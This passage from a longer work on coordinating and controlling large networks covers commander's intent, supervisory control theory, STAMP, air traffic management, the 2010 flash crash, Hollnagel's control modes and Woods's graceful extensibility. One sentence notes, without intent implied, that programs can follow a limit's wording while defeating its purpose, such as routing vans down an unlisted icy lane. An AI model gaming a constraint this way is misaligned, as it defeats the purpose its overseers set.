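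In *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) tested how well this works in four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander received an order from the next level up and wrote a battalion order that included a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander, which gave everyone a chance to clear up misunderstandings.

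For each battalion, an investigator read the orders and invented two events that departed from the plan. In one, the enemy or the situation kept a company from carrying out its mission, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to guide a response to both events. The battalion commander said what he expected each company commander to do. The company commanders then thought aloud on video about what they would do, and the battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether their responses matched his intent.

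Sixteen company commanders each responded to two events, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders counted 17 of these (53%) as matches. Shattuck and Woods accepted only 11 of the 17, or 34% of all episodes. In three of the six they rejected, the company commander stayed in place because he misread the situation, which happened to be what the battalion commander wanted. In the other three, the response differed substantially from the one the battalion commander had described, but the battalion commander accepted it because the officer's thinking was broadly right.

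Excluding the three lucky matches is reasonable, since an officer who misreads one situation may not be lucky in the next. The case for excluding the other three, where the commander accepted a different response, is weaker. Stating an intent is meant to leave the method open, so such a response may be what he should hope for. Including these three gives 14 matches out of 32, or 44%. More than half of the responses still failed to match, despite careful preparation and in an organisation that trains its officers to communicate intent.

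The officers whose responses matched began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the order and its statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed generally didn't refer to the intent. Some made tactical errors or waited for more information, and others stuck to their assigned mission even when a major event nearby threatened the larger objective. Officers who had served longer under their battalion commander did no better than newer ones.

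The study had no comparison group without a statement of intent, so it cannot show how much the statement helped. It also measured agreement with a superior rather than success, and the person on the spot may know better than the superior. But agreement matters when units have to coordinate their actions. If each of the forty depots has a 95% chance of interpreting a new priority correctly, two will get it wrong on average, and the manager will not know which ones without checking. Asking each depot what it would do in an unexpected case, as Shattuck and Woods asked the officers, would reveal more than asking whether it had received the message.

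Hollnagel argues in *The ETTO Principle* that machines trade efficiency against thoroughness only if designers build this in, and that they do it by algorithm, whereas people use rules of thumb. An ordinary depot program adds another step, because it cannot act on "safety first" until somebody turns the phrase into settings, such as a lower speed limit or a list of closed roads. That person has to interpret the intent for every situation the program may meet. Agents built on language models can take the instruction in words, but they can misread it, as the company commanders did.

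Giving units only a purpose may also leave them too free. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders a destination and a deadline and left the rest largely to them. Once, an entire brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later wrote that so much improvisation, without strong control, had left endless room for things to go wrong.

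### Changing a plan already under way

When a new priority arrives, units are usually partway through a plan made under the old one. Some departure from a plan is normal even when priorities stay the same. Shattuck and Woods cite a 1987 field study of technicians using an expert system, in which the correct way to solve a problem differed from the prescribed one in 78% of cases. They also describe two opposite errors from studies of nuclear power plants. Operators may keep following a rule after circumstances have changed, or they may adapt it without knowing enough to reach the goal.

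Changing the plan can lose more time than it saves. Gary Klein and Linda Pierce (2001) described a battalion commander who realised that his plan was running into trouble and knew how to improve it, but kept to it because too many groups would have needed to hear about the change and his communications were unreliable. He may well have been right. If a better plan would save an hour and it takes two minutes to inform each group, one after another, the change is worthwhile with ten groups but not with forty. A large network can therefore be stuck with a plan that everyone in charge knows is second best.

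How easy a plan is to change depends partly on how it is written. Klein and Pierce found that detailed, closely integrated plans were harder to adapt once under way than broad plans made of separate modules. A depot with its own vans can hold them back without consulting anyone, but when one van serves three depots in turn, holding it at the first disrupts the schedules of the other two. Sharing the van makes better use of it, though, which matters most when vans are scarce. The planner faces the first of Hoffman and Woods's trade-offs, because the plan that works best on an ordinary day leaves the least slack for delays when it snows.

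Stopping the old plan also takes work. Operators may have to bring machines to a safe state or finish tasks they cannot interrupt before starting the new plan. The depots, for instance, may need to get vans already on the road to a safe place before they can hold the rest. Any estimate of how quickly a network can change its priorities should include this time, even if every unit has already acknowledged the order.

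Planners can make later changes easier by recording the reason for each step and who depends on it. For example, people can safely delay a van if they know it leaves at six only to avoid traffic, but will look for another route if they know it carries a hospital's blood supplies. Gauthereau and Hollnagel (2005) studied how staff adapted the plans for a shutdown at a nuclear power plant. The central plan gave staff a common picture of the work, and they improvised individual tasks within it while keeping the overall objectives in mind. This was a single case, and a planned shutdown allows more time for discussion than a snowstorm does.

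## Governing by constraints instead of commands

A command tells a unit what to do, whereas a constraint limits what it may do and lets it choose within that limit. For example, "Send van 12 by the coast road at 9:05" is a command, while "No vans above 300 metres until noon" is a constraint that still lets each depot choose its vans, loads and departure times.

Constraints need far fewer messages than commands. Forty depots that each decide something every five minutes make 2,880 decisions in a six-hour morning. Head office would have to send 2,880 orders to command them all, and the depots would first have to report on their vans, parcels and roads. The altitude limit takes one broadcast, however many decisions follow. With eighty depots the number of orders doubles to 5,760, but somebody still writes only one limit, so the command complexity stays constant. Coupling widens the gap, because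 the right order for one depot then depends on what the others are doing.

The drawback is that the same limit applies in every situation. The altitude limit stops a van with snow chains that could have crossed the hill safely, but does not prevent another from skidding at 250 metres. The limit also does not ensure that parcels are delivered, because a depot that sends out no vans complies with it. Constraints therefore have to prevent harm while leaving enough freedom to do the work.

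### What a supervisor can forbid

In the 1980s, the control engineers Ramadge and Wonham worked out exactly which limits are enforceable. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* describes a process as a sequence of events, such as a machine starting a job, finishing it or breaking down. Their "supervisor" is usually a program, so they use "supervisory control" in a narrower sense than Sheridan did. The supervisor follows the events and can forbid some of those that might come next. Ramadge and Wonham call the events it can forbid controllable and the others uncontrollable. For example, the supervisor can keep a machine from starting a job, but it cannot keep a running machine from breaking down. In the basic theory, it also cannot make events happen.

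Let *L* be the set of all event sequences that the process can physically produce, and let *K* be the set of sequences that a specification permits, including every prefix of each permitted sequence. Let Σᵤ be the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor can enforce *K* if and only if *K*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*. This means that whenever an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted sequence, the longer sequence must also be permitted. Otherwise the process could violate the specification through an event that the supervisor cannot prevent.

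Their best-known example puts a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, though the animals could be driverless vehicles in a factory. Each animal has its own doors, and the supervisor can close all of them except one that lets the cat pass between rooms 1 and 3. The animals must never share a room, and they must always be able to get back to where they started. If the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3, the supervisor cannot stop the cat from joining the mouse. It therefore has to prevent that arrangement too, by closing another door earlier. In the solution, either animal may leave its starting room first, and the other then stays shut in.

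Many specifications fail the test, but each has a single largest part that passes, though that part may be empty. Designers can compute it if the process has a finite number of states. A supervisor built from it forbids no more than it must. Without that limit, a supervisor could often meet the specification by forbidding everything it can, like the depot that sends out no vans.

Missing information makes the limits stricter. Ramadge and Wonham also consider two vehicles that must never be in the same section of a one-way track with four sections. The supervisor gets no signal when a vehicle enters the second section. Their solution keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first has reached the last section, even though the second vehicle could often have waited safely further along.

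### Two sensible rules that stop a factory

Suppose machine A makes parts and puts each one on a tray that holds a single part. Machine B takes the part from the tray and tests it. Good parts leave the factory. Faulty ones go on a shelf, which also holds a single part, and A collects them from there for repair. A can also start new parts. Nobody can control when a machine finishes or whether a part passes the test. Each machine has one rule:

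- A may start work only when the tray is empty.
- B may take a part only when the shelf is empty.

Each machine thus makes sure it has somewhere to put its output before it begins. Either rule alone could let the other machine's space overflow, but it could not bring the factory to a halt. Together they can:

| Step | Tray | Shelf |
|---|---|---|
| A makes part 1 | Part 1 | Empty |
| B takes part 1 and begins the test | Empty | Empty |
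| A starts and finishes part 2 | Part 2 | Empty |
| B rejects part 1 | Part 2 | Part 1 |

Machine A cannot start because the tray is full, and only machine B can empty the tray. B cannot take a part because the shelf is full, and only A can empty the shelf. Both machines are working and following their rules, but neither has a permitted move.

A supervisor cannot prevent this jam by forbidding the last step, because nobody can forbid a part to be faulty. Nobody can stop A from finishing part 2 once it has started, so the last event the supervisor could have prevented was the start of part 2. Working backwards through every combination leads to a single rule: A may start a new part only when no other part is in the loop. The factory then never jams, but only one machine works at a time. If the shelf had room for two parts, the limit could rise to two and both machines could work at once.

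Local rules often combine without trouble. Ramadge and Wonham describe a factory in which two machines feed a buffer and a third empties it, with requirements about the buffer and the order of repairs. Four small supervisors, each enforcing one requirement, have the same effect as a single supervisor with 96 states. One prevents overflow by forbidding the feeder machines to start when the number already working equals the number of empty slots. But someone had to check that the four supervisors would not block one another.

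### The cost of checking, and a way to divide the rule

The factory with the tray and shelf has only 16 combinations of idle or working machines and full or empty spaces, so a person can check them by hand. The number rises steeply as machines are added. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, give the example of ten machines with five states each, which have 5¹⁰ joint states. The last column below assumes a computer that checks a million states a second:

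| Machines with five states each | Joint states | Time to check each state once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 10 seconds |
| 20 | About 95 trillion | 3 years |
| 30 | About 931 quintillion | 30 million years |

When the states follow a regular pattern, programs can avoid much of this work by storing a formula instead of a list. Wonham and colleagues cite a supervisor for the patient table of a magnetic resonance scanner, a system with more than six billion states. Even so, they report that industry has made little use of the theory, mostly because it lacks suitable software. Writing a separate supervisor for each requirement takes much less computation, but they call such supervisors "myopic" because none accounts for its interactions with the others. Making sure that they never deadlock can require the calculation that the designers were trying to avoid.

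Supervisor localisation is a way to enforce a global rule without a central supervisor. Designers first compute a supervisor for the whole system. An algorithm then derives a controller for each machine that can forbid only that machine's own events, and identifies which events elsewhere the controller must be notified of. Cai and Wonham (2013), in *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems based on State Tree Structures*, prove that the local controllers together produce exactly the same behaviour as the global supervisor.

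In the factory with the tray and shelf, A's controller needs one rule and one kind of message. The rule forbids a new part until B reports that the previous one has passed. B needs no rule, because when the only part in the loop is on the tray, the shelf must be empty. The need for B's report comes out of the calculation and was not decided beforehand. *Localization of DES Supervisory Control with Event Reduction* (2017) presents a later method that aims to reduce the traffic between controllers by shortening the list of events each one must follow.

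Localisation reduces the number of messages sent while the system runs, but designers must still first compute the global supervisor or split the system into pieces small enough to handle. The proof of identical behaviour also assumes that messages arrive promptly. According to Wonham and colleagues, when messages can be late, the general problem of designing several supervisors that each see only part of the process is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

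### Accidents as constraints that nobody enforced

Nobody can list every event that a regulator, a manager or a tired technician might cause. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which keeps the idea of constraints without the exhaustive calculation. In STAMP, safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, and an accident happens when the system fails to enforce the constraints that keep those interactions safe. This can happen even when every part is working, as in the jammed factory.

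An analyst using STAMP draws a control structure, a diagram of who constrains whom. For the Spanish grid, it would run from the government and the regulator through Red Eléctrica to the power stations and their relays. Each level constrains the one below and receives reports back from it. Each controller, human or automatic, has a model of the process below it and may choose a harmful action because that model is wrong. In April 2025, the rules already required plants to withstand the voltages at which some of them disconnected. In STAMP's terms, the constraint existed, but the levels above had not made sure that the relay settings matched it.

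The analyst then takes each action a controller can perform and asks how it could lead to harm. There are four kinds of unsafe control action. Here the action is holding flights on the ground because of a storm at their destination:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when action is needed | Flights take off and circle near the storm, running low on fuel |
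| The controller acts, and the action causes harm | Waiting aircraft fill the taxiways, so arriving ones have nowhere to go |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The hold begins after most of the flights have left |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | Flights leave while the storm is still over the airport |

The list helps because an engineer looking for broken parts may consider only the first kind. But the analyst must still decide which situations to imagine, and in hindsight almost any accident looks like the result of a missing constraint. A fair test of STAMP would be whether its users find hazards in advance that other analysts miss.

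Leveson and Hollnagel disagree about how much safety can come from constraints. Hollnagel's Safety-II approach studies what goes right in everyday work as well as what goes wrong. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls it "a giant step backward" because it relies too heavily on the people operating the system. She argues that engineers have to build flexibility and resilience into the system as a whole. She also rejects the claim that safety competes with productivity, because accidents are very costly. The jammed factory gives some support to both sides of the productivity question. The rule that keeps it running leaves one machine idle at any moment, which is a real loss, but without the rule the factory eventually produces nothing. Leveson is defending her own approach against a rival, and she considers only Hollnagel's two books on the subject. Still, her objection to relying on operators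 is strong for large networks, where people often have too little time or information to make up for a missing constraint.

### Air traffic limits that pass both ways

Air traffic managers in the United States have tried commands, permissions and constraints on the same flights. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) national command center and the traffic managers at its regional centers keep traffic within the capacity of airports and airspace. Airline dispatchers plan flights and know what a delay or a longer route would cost. *Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System* (Smith, McCoy and Orasanu, 2001) describes how the division of work between the FAA and the airlines changed.

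At first the FAA told airlines which routes to fly, although several routes might have suited the FAA equally well and only the airline knew which was cheapest. From 1992, airlines could ask for a different route. One airline made about 15,000 requests in a year, and the FAA approved roughly three-quarters of them, which saved more than 13 million pounds of fuel. Each side also learned from the discussions what mattered to the other. However, every request took staff time on both sides, and the airlines thought the FAA was too cautious.

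In 1995 the FAA began a programme that let airlines file the routes they wanted, within certain limits. Traffic managers could suspend it in part of the country, for instance in severe weather, and controllers could still change a route in flight. Airlines no longer needed permission for their routes, but their dispatchers also lost the conversations in which they had learned where traffic was heavy. One dispatcher compared planning under the programme to "shooting ducks in the dark". Flights from Washington to Cincinnati, filed at 35,000 or 39,000 feet, regularly had to stay at 27,000 or below because of crossing traffic. Airlines filed so many midday flights from southern California to Dallas on the same northern route that traffic managers sent some back to the southern one, which reduced or cancelled the fuel savings.

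Some airlines' choices also harmed other airlines. A single flight crossing the departure routes from New York at the wrong moment could delay departures by 10 to 15%, according to Smith, Billings and colleagues in *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Work in the National Airspace System*. Better information would not have solved this, because one airline benefited from the crossing route while another suffered the delays. An earlier report by Smith, Billings and colleagues, *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (1999), concludes that competing airlines sometimes need a neutral referee. It also recommends control at the least restrictive level possible, much as Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor blocks only what it must.

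Later arrangements came closer to this:

| Arrangement | The FAA decides | The airline decides |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned routes | The route of each flight | Whether to operate the flight |
| Routes by permission, from 1992 | Whether to approve each request | Which routes to request |
| Routes by choice, from 1995 | When to suspend the programme or change a route | The route it files |
| Arrival slots | How many flights each airline may land in each period | Which of its flights use the slots |
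| Low-altitude departures | Which available flights stay low | Which flights are unavailable |

When bad weather reduced an airport's capacity, the FAA used to hold particular flights on the ground. It only needed to limit the number of arrivals, so it now gives airlines arrival slots and lets them choose which flights use them. An airline with three slots and five flights can land the three whose passengers have connections to catch.

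Under the procedure for low-altitude departures, traffic managers and airlines each set limits for the other. When the high airspace north of New York became overloaded on some evenings, traffic managers used to stop all northbound departures, often for about 45 minutes. Now they warn the airlines at least two hours ahead. The airlines identify any flights that cannot stay low, perhaps because they lack the fuel, and fuel the others for either altitude. Shortly before departure, the traffic managers choose two to four flights to stay at 22,000 feet. The managers make this choice because only they can see the traffic at that moment, but they choose only from flights that the airlines have not ruled out.

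These accounts come from researchers who were also developing tools for the airlines and the FAA, and who reported fuel savings and examples more often than controlled comparisons. Smith and colleagues conclude that airlines benefited significantly from choosing routes freely, but could have benefited more if dispatchers had known more about the limits that other traffic placed on their choices.

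### A five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a program selling for a large fund helped set off a stock market crash in which automated trading moved too fast for people to control. The fund wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are S&P 500 futures. The program's only constraint was that each minute it aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains.

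This precaution relied on heavy trading meaning plenty of buyers, which is not always the case. Fast trading firms bought at first, then began selling too, and soon were passing the same contracts back and forth. All of this counted as volume, so the program sold faster. Between 14:32 and 14:45 it sold about 35,000 contracts. According to the final report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), longer-term sellers as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts in that time than longer-term buyers bought.

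At 14:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level, and the safeguard pauses trading when it detects such a cascade. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, explains that people and programs can submit new orders during the pause, which gives buyers time to appear. When trading resumed at 14:45:33, prices stabilised and then began to recover.

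The exchange could pause trading without knowing who was selling or why, and without instructing each firm separately. Prices stopped falling within seconds of the pause, and the report found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew while trading was stopped, though one crash cannot prove that prices would have kept falling without the pause.

The pause only partly restored the market. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but FIA reports that far fewer orders were waiting than before the crash. The fund's program kept selling until 14:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause also did not cover individual shares, where a second crisis was beginning as buyers withdrew. According to the final report, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from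 their levels moments earlier.

Five seconds was enough here because no bad news could justify such a sudden fall. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the two regulators concluded that the pause had worked well but could be too short after a major news event. Buyers would then need time to work out what the shares were worth, and a pause can only help if someone is willing to buy.

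### When constraints clash, age or have to give way

The exchanges that traded individual shares had their own safeguards, which differed from one exchange to another. Euromoney's *FX comment* quotes the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, as saying the disruption was "exacerbated by disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges". If one exchange slows trading in a share and another does not, sellers can take their orders to the second, which may have even fewer buyers. As in the factory, testing each safeguard only where its designers installed it is not enough.

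Constraints also go out of date when what they govern changes. Dividing American airspace into high and low sectors worked while short flights used propeller aircraft, which mostly stayed low. By about 2000, airlines were buying small jets, 534 in one year compared with 25 turboprops, and the jets crowded into the high sectors. From 1995, the free choice of routes also changed traffic patterns and added to the demand there. *Polycentric Control*, an essay on layers of constraint in organisations, warns that limits which suited past conditions may become unstable when the work changes. Giving each limit a review date and recording the conditions it assumes would help people notice when those conditions no longer hold.

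People work around limits that put them at a disadvantage. An airline that gains nothing by giving up an arrival slot it cannot use might keep the slot in case its plans change. The FAA and the airlines dealt with this by rewarding airlines for reporting slots they cannot use. If an airline reports that it cannot use its 15:00 slot, a program looks for another airline's flight that can move up from, say, 15:30, and gives the first airline the 15:30 slot in exchange. Programs can also follow the wording of a limit but defeat its purpose, without any intention to evade it. For example, a route planner with a list of roads closed for ice may send vans down an unlisted lane that is just as icy.

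Sometimes a constraint should be relaxed, and designers need to decide in advance who may do so. In the jammed factory, a worker could lift the part off the tray and put it on a bench. This breaks the limit of one finished part waiting for B, but it harms nobody and gets both machines moving. A worker at a power station who raises the voltage at which a relay trips may save the grid or destroy a generator, and cannot tell which from the control panel. It makes sense to let people on the spot relax limits that protect only their own unit, and to require them to warn anyone else who relies on a limit. *Polycentric Control* adds that people close to the work need more discretion when conditions change quickly, because people at higher levels take longer to understand what is happening. People disagree about whether those levels should form a hierarchy at all.

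Under American aviation law, the pilot in command may break any flight rule in an emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency demands, and must explain the decision in writing if the FAA asks. This leaves the decision to someone who can act in seconds, but it applies only once there is an emergency.

Smith, McCoy and Orasanu describe a flight from Dallas to Miami. The dispatcher and the captain agreed on a route around the east side of a line of thunderstorms, and one control centre approved it. The next centre refused it because the east coast was already congested, and sent the aircraft back to its original route. The controller there had no information about the storms further south, and the dispatcher, who was handling about 30 other flights, did not notice the change. The storms then closed Miami and cut the aircraft off from every alternative airport it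 could use. It eventually landed at Miami, low on fuel, after passing through severe turbulence. The limit on east coast traffic was reasonable, but it should have been relaxed when the controller refused the route, at which point the captain had no emergency to declare and the controller had no reason to expect one.

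## How control is lost and regained under load

The crew of the flight from Dallas to Miami gradually lost control of their situation. Before take-off, they and their dispatcher could choose among several routes and several alternate airports. By the time storms closed Miami, they had no other airport within reach. They could still steer the aircraft the whole way, so their loss of control was only partial.

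Hollnagel described such degrees of control in 1993 in his contextual control model (COCOM). Whereas the four loops of ECOM all run at the same time, COCOM has four modes, which differ in how far ahead people are thinking when they choose their next action. The examples in the table are for a controller in a gas network where the pressure has begun to fall:

| Mode | What guides the next action | Example |
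|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Long-term goals and a view of the whole situation | The controller works out the day's demand and agrees with the other areas who will take more gas, and when |
| Tactical | Known rules and procedures, applied a short way ahead | The controller follows the usual procedure for drawing gas from storage |
| Opportunistic | Habit, or whatever stands out on the screen | An alarm sounds and the controller opens the nearest valve |
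| Scrambled | Haste or panic | The controller opens and closes valves without waiting to see what happens |

The mode depends largely on how much time people have compared with how much they need. Suppose the pressure is 14 bar, must stay above 10 and is falling by half a bar a minute. The controller has eight minutes, and agreeing a plan with the other areas takes six, so a strategic response is possible. If the pressure falls twice as fast, the controller has only four minutes, which is still enough for the usual three-minute procedure. But if that procedure turns out to be the wrong one, the controller has a minute left and will probably try anything. A correct action instead slows the fall, giving the controller more time to think about the next step.

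In COCOM, control depends most on how much time people believe they have. A controller who wrongly thinks there is no time may panic, and one who wrongly thinks there is plenty may still be planning when time runs out. In coupled systems, trouble arrives sooner because it can spread from other subsystems, and a good response takes longer because more people have to agree to it.

### Twenty-four teams and a gas network

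In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues trained 24 teams of four for an hour, then had them run a simulated gas network for about an hour. Each person controlled one of four areas. Demand could change at any moment, and changes to the total flow carried heavy financial penalties, so the best solution was usually for one area to take less gas when another needed more. Half of the teams shared a room, and half worked in separate rooms linked by telephone and video. Half saw a three-dimensional picture of the valves, pipes and storage, and half saw a hexagon that changed shape as their area moved away from its ideal state. Six teams worked under each of the four combinations of room arrangement and display.

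One of the researchers watched the recordings and assigned every minute to a mode. The teams changed mode 280 times:

| Change between | Times towards scrambled | Times towards strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic and tactical | 17 | 5 |
| Tactical and opportunistic | 87 | 77 |
| Opportunistic and scrambled | 44 | 45 |
| Strategic and opportunistic, skipping tactical | 2 | 0 |
| Tactical and scrambled, skipping opportunistic | 3 | 0 |

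Hollnagel had predicted that people would pass through the modes in order, and 275 of the changes (98%) were to a neighbouring mode. If the teams had moved at random from each mode to any of the other three, the share would have been about 59%. Three of the five exceptions were from tactical to scrambled, which the researchers' version of the prediction allowed.

The coding may be a weakness. A second researcher coded only three of the 24 recordings, and the two sets of codes had a rank correlation of 0.793. This strong correlation shows that the coders' ratings tended to rise and fall together, but not how often they chose the same mode. Coders might also label a minute as opportunistic when half of it was tactical work and half was panic, which would make the changes look more orderly than they were.

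Stanton and colleagues point out that the teams often recovered during the hour, moving from scrambled to opportunistic control and from opportunistic to tactical. But they left the strategic mode 19 times and returned to it only five times, so going back to following procedures seems to have been much easier than going back to thinking about the whole network.

Teams in the same room spent more time in tactical control than remote teams with the hexagon display, and less time in scrambled control than remote teams with the three-dimensional one. Members of some remote teams said nothing to each other for the first few minutes and tended to act alone, which the task penalised. The researchers did not systematically compare the teams' results on the task, so the experiment cannot show that strategic teams ran the network better.

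Three-quarters of the participants were students, and their mistakes could not cause a real explosion. A simulation like this is useful for comparing rooms and displays because every team faces a similar task. It is less useful for predicting what an experienced crew would do in a sudden disaster. No team went directly from strategic to scrambled control, but perhaps nothing in the simulation happened fast enough to cause that change.

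### Saturation and the margin of manoeuvre

COCOM describes one person or team at a time. In a network, how much time a team has also depends on its own reserves and on whether its neighbours will help. Woods's 2018 theory of graceful extensibility centres on these two factors.

A unit in this theory can be a person, a team, a machine or a whole organisation. Its margin of manoeuvre, which Woods calls "capacity for maneuver", is the capacity it has left to handle the next surprise. A unit with no margin left is saturated. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* defines the risk of saturation by comparing the remaining margin with what current and upcoming events will demand. Three free ambulances are enough for two calls in the next hour but not for five. Managing this risk is Woods's answer to Hollnagel's question about what it means to be in control. On this view,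 the owner of Ashby's water bath was losing control as the heater approached full power, even though the temperature had not changed.

A brittle system works well until it reaches its limit, and then its performance collapses. Graceful extensibility is the opposite, the ability to stretch beyond the usual limit when something unexpected happens. For example, the physician Richard Cook described in 2006 how the staff of a full intensive care unit often know which patient is well enough to move out if a sicker one arrives. The unit can then admit the new patient even though its beds were full, but the transfer adds work for the ward that receives the other patient.

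Woods starts from two assumptions, that resources are always finite and that change continues. From these he derives ten statements, which he calls proto-theorems because they still need testing. Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, set them out in full. In brief, they are:

| Group | Proto-theorem |
|---|---|
| Managing the risk of saturation | 1. Every unit has a limited capacity to adapt |
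| | 2. Some events will exceed that capacity, and a unit that cannot respond to them is brittle |
| | 3. Every unit therefore needs a way to extend its capacity when saturation threatens |
| Networks of units | 4. No unit can manage the risk of saturation alone |
| | 5. Neighbours can extend or reduce a unit's capacity to manage the risk |
| | 6. Units pursuing their own goals put pressure on others, which then change how they balance theirs |
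| Getting round the limits | 7. A unit needs one kind of capacity for normal work and another for when it is close to saturation, and each limits the other |
| | 8. Every unit sees and acts from its own position, and no position is best |
| | 9. Every view hides something, so units have to compare views |
| | 10. A unit's picture of its own and others' capacity is always partly wrong and needs constant correction |

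The first statement follows directly from the assumption that resources are finite, but the fifth is an observation about how organisations behave, so the derivation is not a mathematical proof.

### Lending capacity to a neighbour

The fourth and fifth proto-theorems matter most in a large network. Suppose two fire stations have four crews each, and the number of crews each needs at any moment varies randomly around an average of two. At least one station is short of crews about 10% of the time if they do not help each other, but only about 2% of the time if they lend crews freely.

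Lending crews works because the two stations are rarely busy at the same moment. If the same storms always caused the same number of fires in both districts, both stations would run short together about 5% of the time, and neither would have a crew to lend. Coupling can therefore leave a unit without help when it needs it. A network that relies on lending should include some neighbours unlikely to be in trouble at the same time.

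Lending also burdens the lender, because the crew is not available at home and somebody has to arrange the loan. Woods argues in *Resilience is a Verb* that units will accept this burden if they trust the others to do the same for them later, which he calls reciprocity. He adds that pressure to follow rules and meet each unit's own targets weakens reciprocity. For example, a station chief whose superiors look only at the station's own response times has a good reason to keep every crew at home.

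A saturated unit may be too busy to ask for help, so its neighbours cannot always wait for a request. In the theory, a good neighbour notices when another unit is working harder and harder to stay in control, and helps before it fails. Shuttle controllers could do this because NASA's voice loops let them hear when a colleague was busy.

### Three patterns of failure

*Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (Woods and Branlat, 2011) describes three ways in which people and systems stop coping. The first is decompensation, in which a system compensates for a growing problem, and so appears normal, until it can compensate no further. *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* mentions aircraft accidents involving uneven lift and what Woods calls "strong silent automation". If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can keep the aircraft level by moving the control surfaces further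 and further. When the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, the aircraft can suddenly roll, and the crew have only seconds to find out why.

People can also fall behind because a problem grows too fast. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital turned 212 orders into four million trades in 45 minutes. Woods puts the firm's loss at $484 million.

Urban firefighting shows why people have to ask for help early. Woods warns that a commander who waits until the need for more crews is definite has waited too long. Suppose the commander has two free crews, the fire ties up another crew every four minutes, and extra crews take 15 minutes to arrive. The last free crew goes in after eight minutes, and the commander needs another after 12. Even if the commander asks for help now, while both crews are still free, it will arrive three minutes too late.

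Those three minutes matter because an uncontained fire grows. Suppose five crews could hold a fire but the commander has only four. If the fire doubles in size before help arrives, it will take ten crews to hold it, and the commander will be six short instead of one. Woods therefore advises commanders to keep crews in reserve and to "avoid all hands situations", in which every crew is already fighting the fire. Some early requests for help will prove unnecessary, but those crews can go home, so the usual result is a wasted journey and less cover elsewhere for a while.

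In the second pattern, units work at cross purposes, each doing something sensible for itself that makes matters worse for the others. For instance, two fire crews attacking from opposite sides of a building can drive heat and smoke towards each other. In *Colliding Dilemmas*, Stephens, Woods and colleagues examine how such local strategies interact in a hospital. A nearly full ward can protect its staff and keep some margin of manoeuvre by accepting new patients slowly. Those patients wait in the emergency department, where they take up beds and nurses, leaving the department less margin to handle the next ambulance. The relays that disconnected Spanish power plants in 2025 had a similar effect on other plants, but within seconds.

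The third pattern is clinging to an approach that used to work. Woods gives the example of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. Foam had struck shuttles before and they had landed safely. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, managers discounted growing evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside safe limits.

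Each pattern needs a different remedy. More reserves help against decompensation, but they do little when hospital departments get in each other's way. They may also let managers stick with an outdated plan for longer.

### Trains and signallers in the Netherlands

Moerman and colleagues used the theory to study the failure of the Fyra V250, a high-speed train that ran between Amsterdam and Brussels. It took more than 11 years to bring into service, and the manufacturer delivered it five years late. It began carrying passengers on 9 December 2012, even though trial runs had revealed technical faults and winter was beginning. All the trains came out of service on 17 January 2013, after ice had caused one to lose a base plate and others had kept breaking down. The railways had cancelled the older service on the route and had no fallback.

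The researchers divided the ten proto-theorems into 24 smaller patterns and looked for them in reports, internal memos and videos, including material from a parliamentary inquiry. They marked 430 relevant items, narrowed these to 176 and found 21 of the 24 patterns.

Many of the examples concern neighbouring organisations. Faults at the border involved trains and track systems from two countries, so no organisation could fix them alone. The manufacturer did not share everything it knew about defects, and legal agreements left little freedom to change plans. The Dutch state, as the operator's only shareholder, wanted high financial returns but also demanded punctual trains. The operators did extend their capacity in some ways, for example by adding a helpdesk for drivers and more support on the platforms.

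Matching 21 of 24 patterns is weak support for the theory. The researchers chose the case because it was a failure, and some of the patterns, such as the claim that surprises will occur, would fit almost any troubled project. Moerman and colleagues acknowledge that one researcher did all the coding and that the study did not test a rival theory. They also counted a match for the claim that being in control means managing the risk of saturation, although they wrote in their notes that what they found was ordinary risk management.

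The three missing patterns are among the most distinctive in the theory. The researchers found no sign that anyone treated the margin of manoeuvre as a quantity, judged risk by how much of it remained, or distinguished capacity for normal work from capacity for emergencies. One case cannot show whether the organisations failed because they ignored these things, as the theory would suggest, or whether the concepts do not describe how such organisations work.

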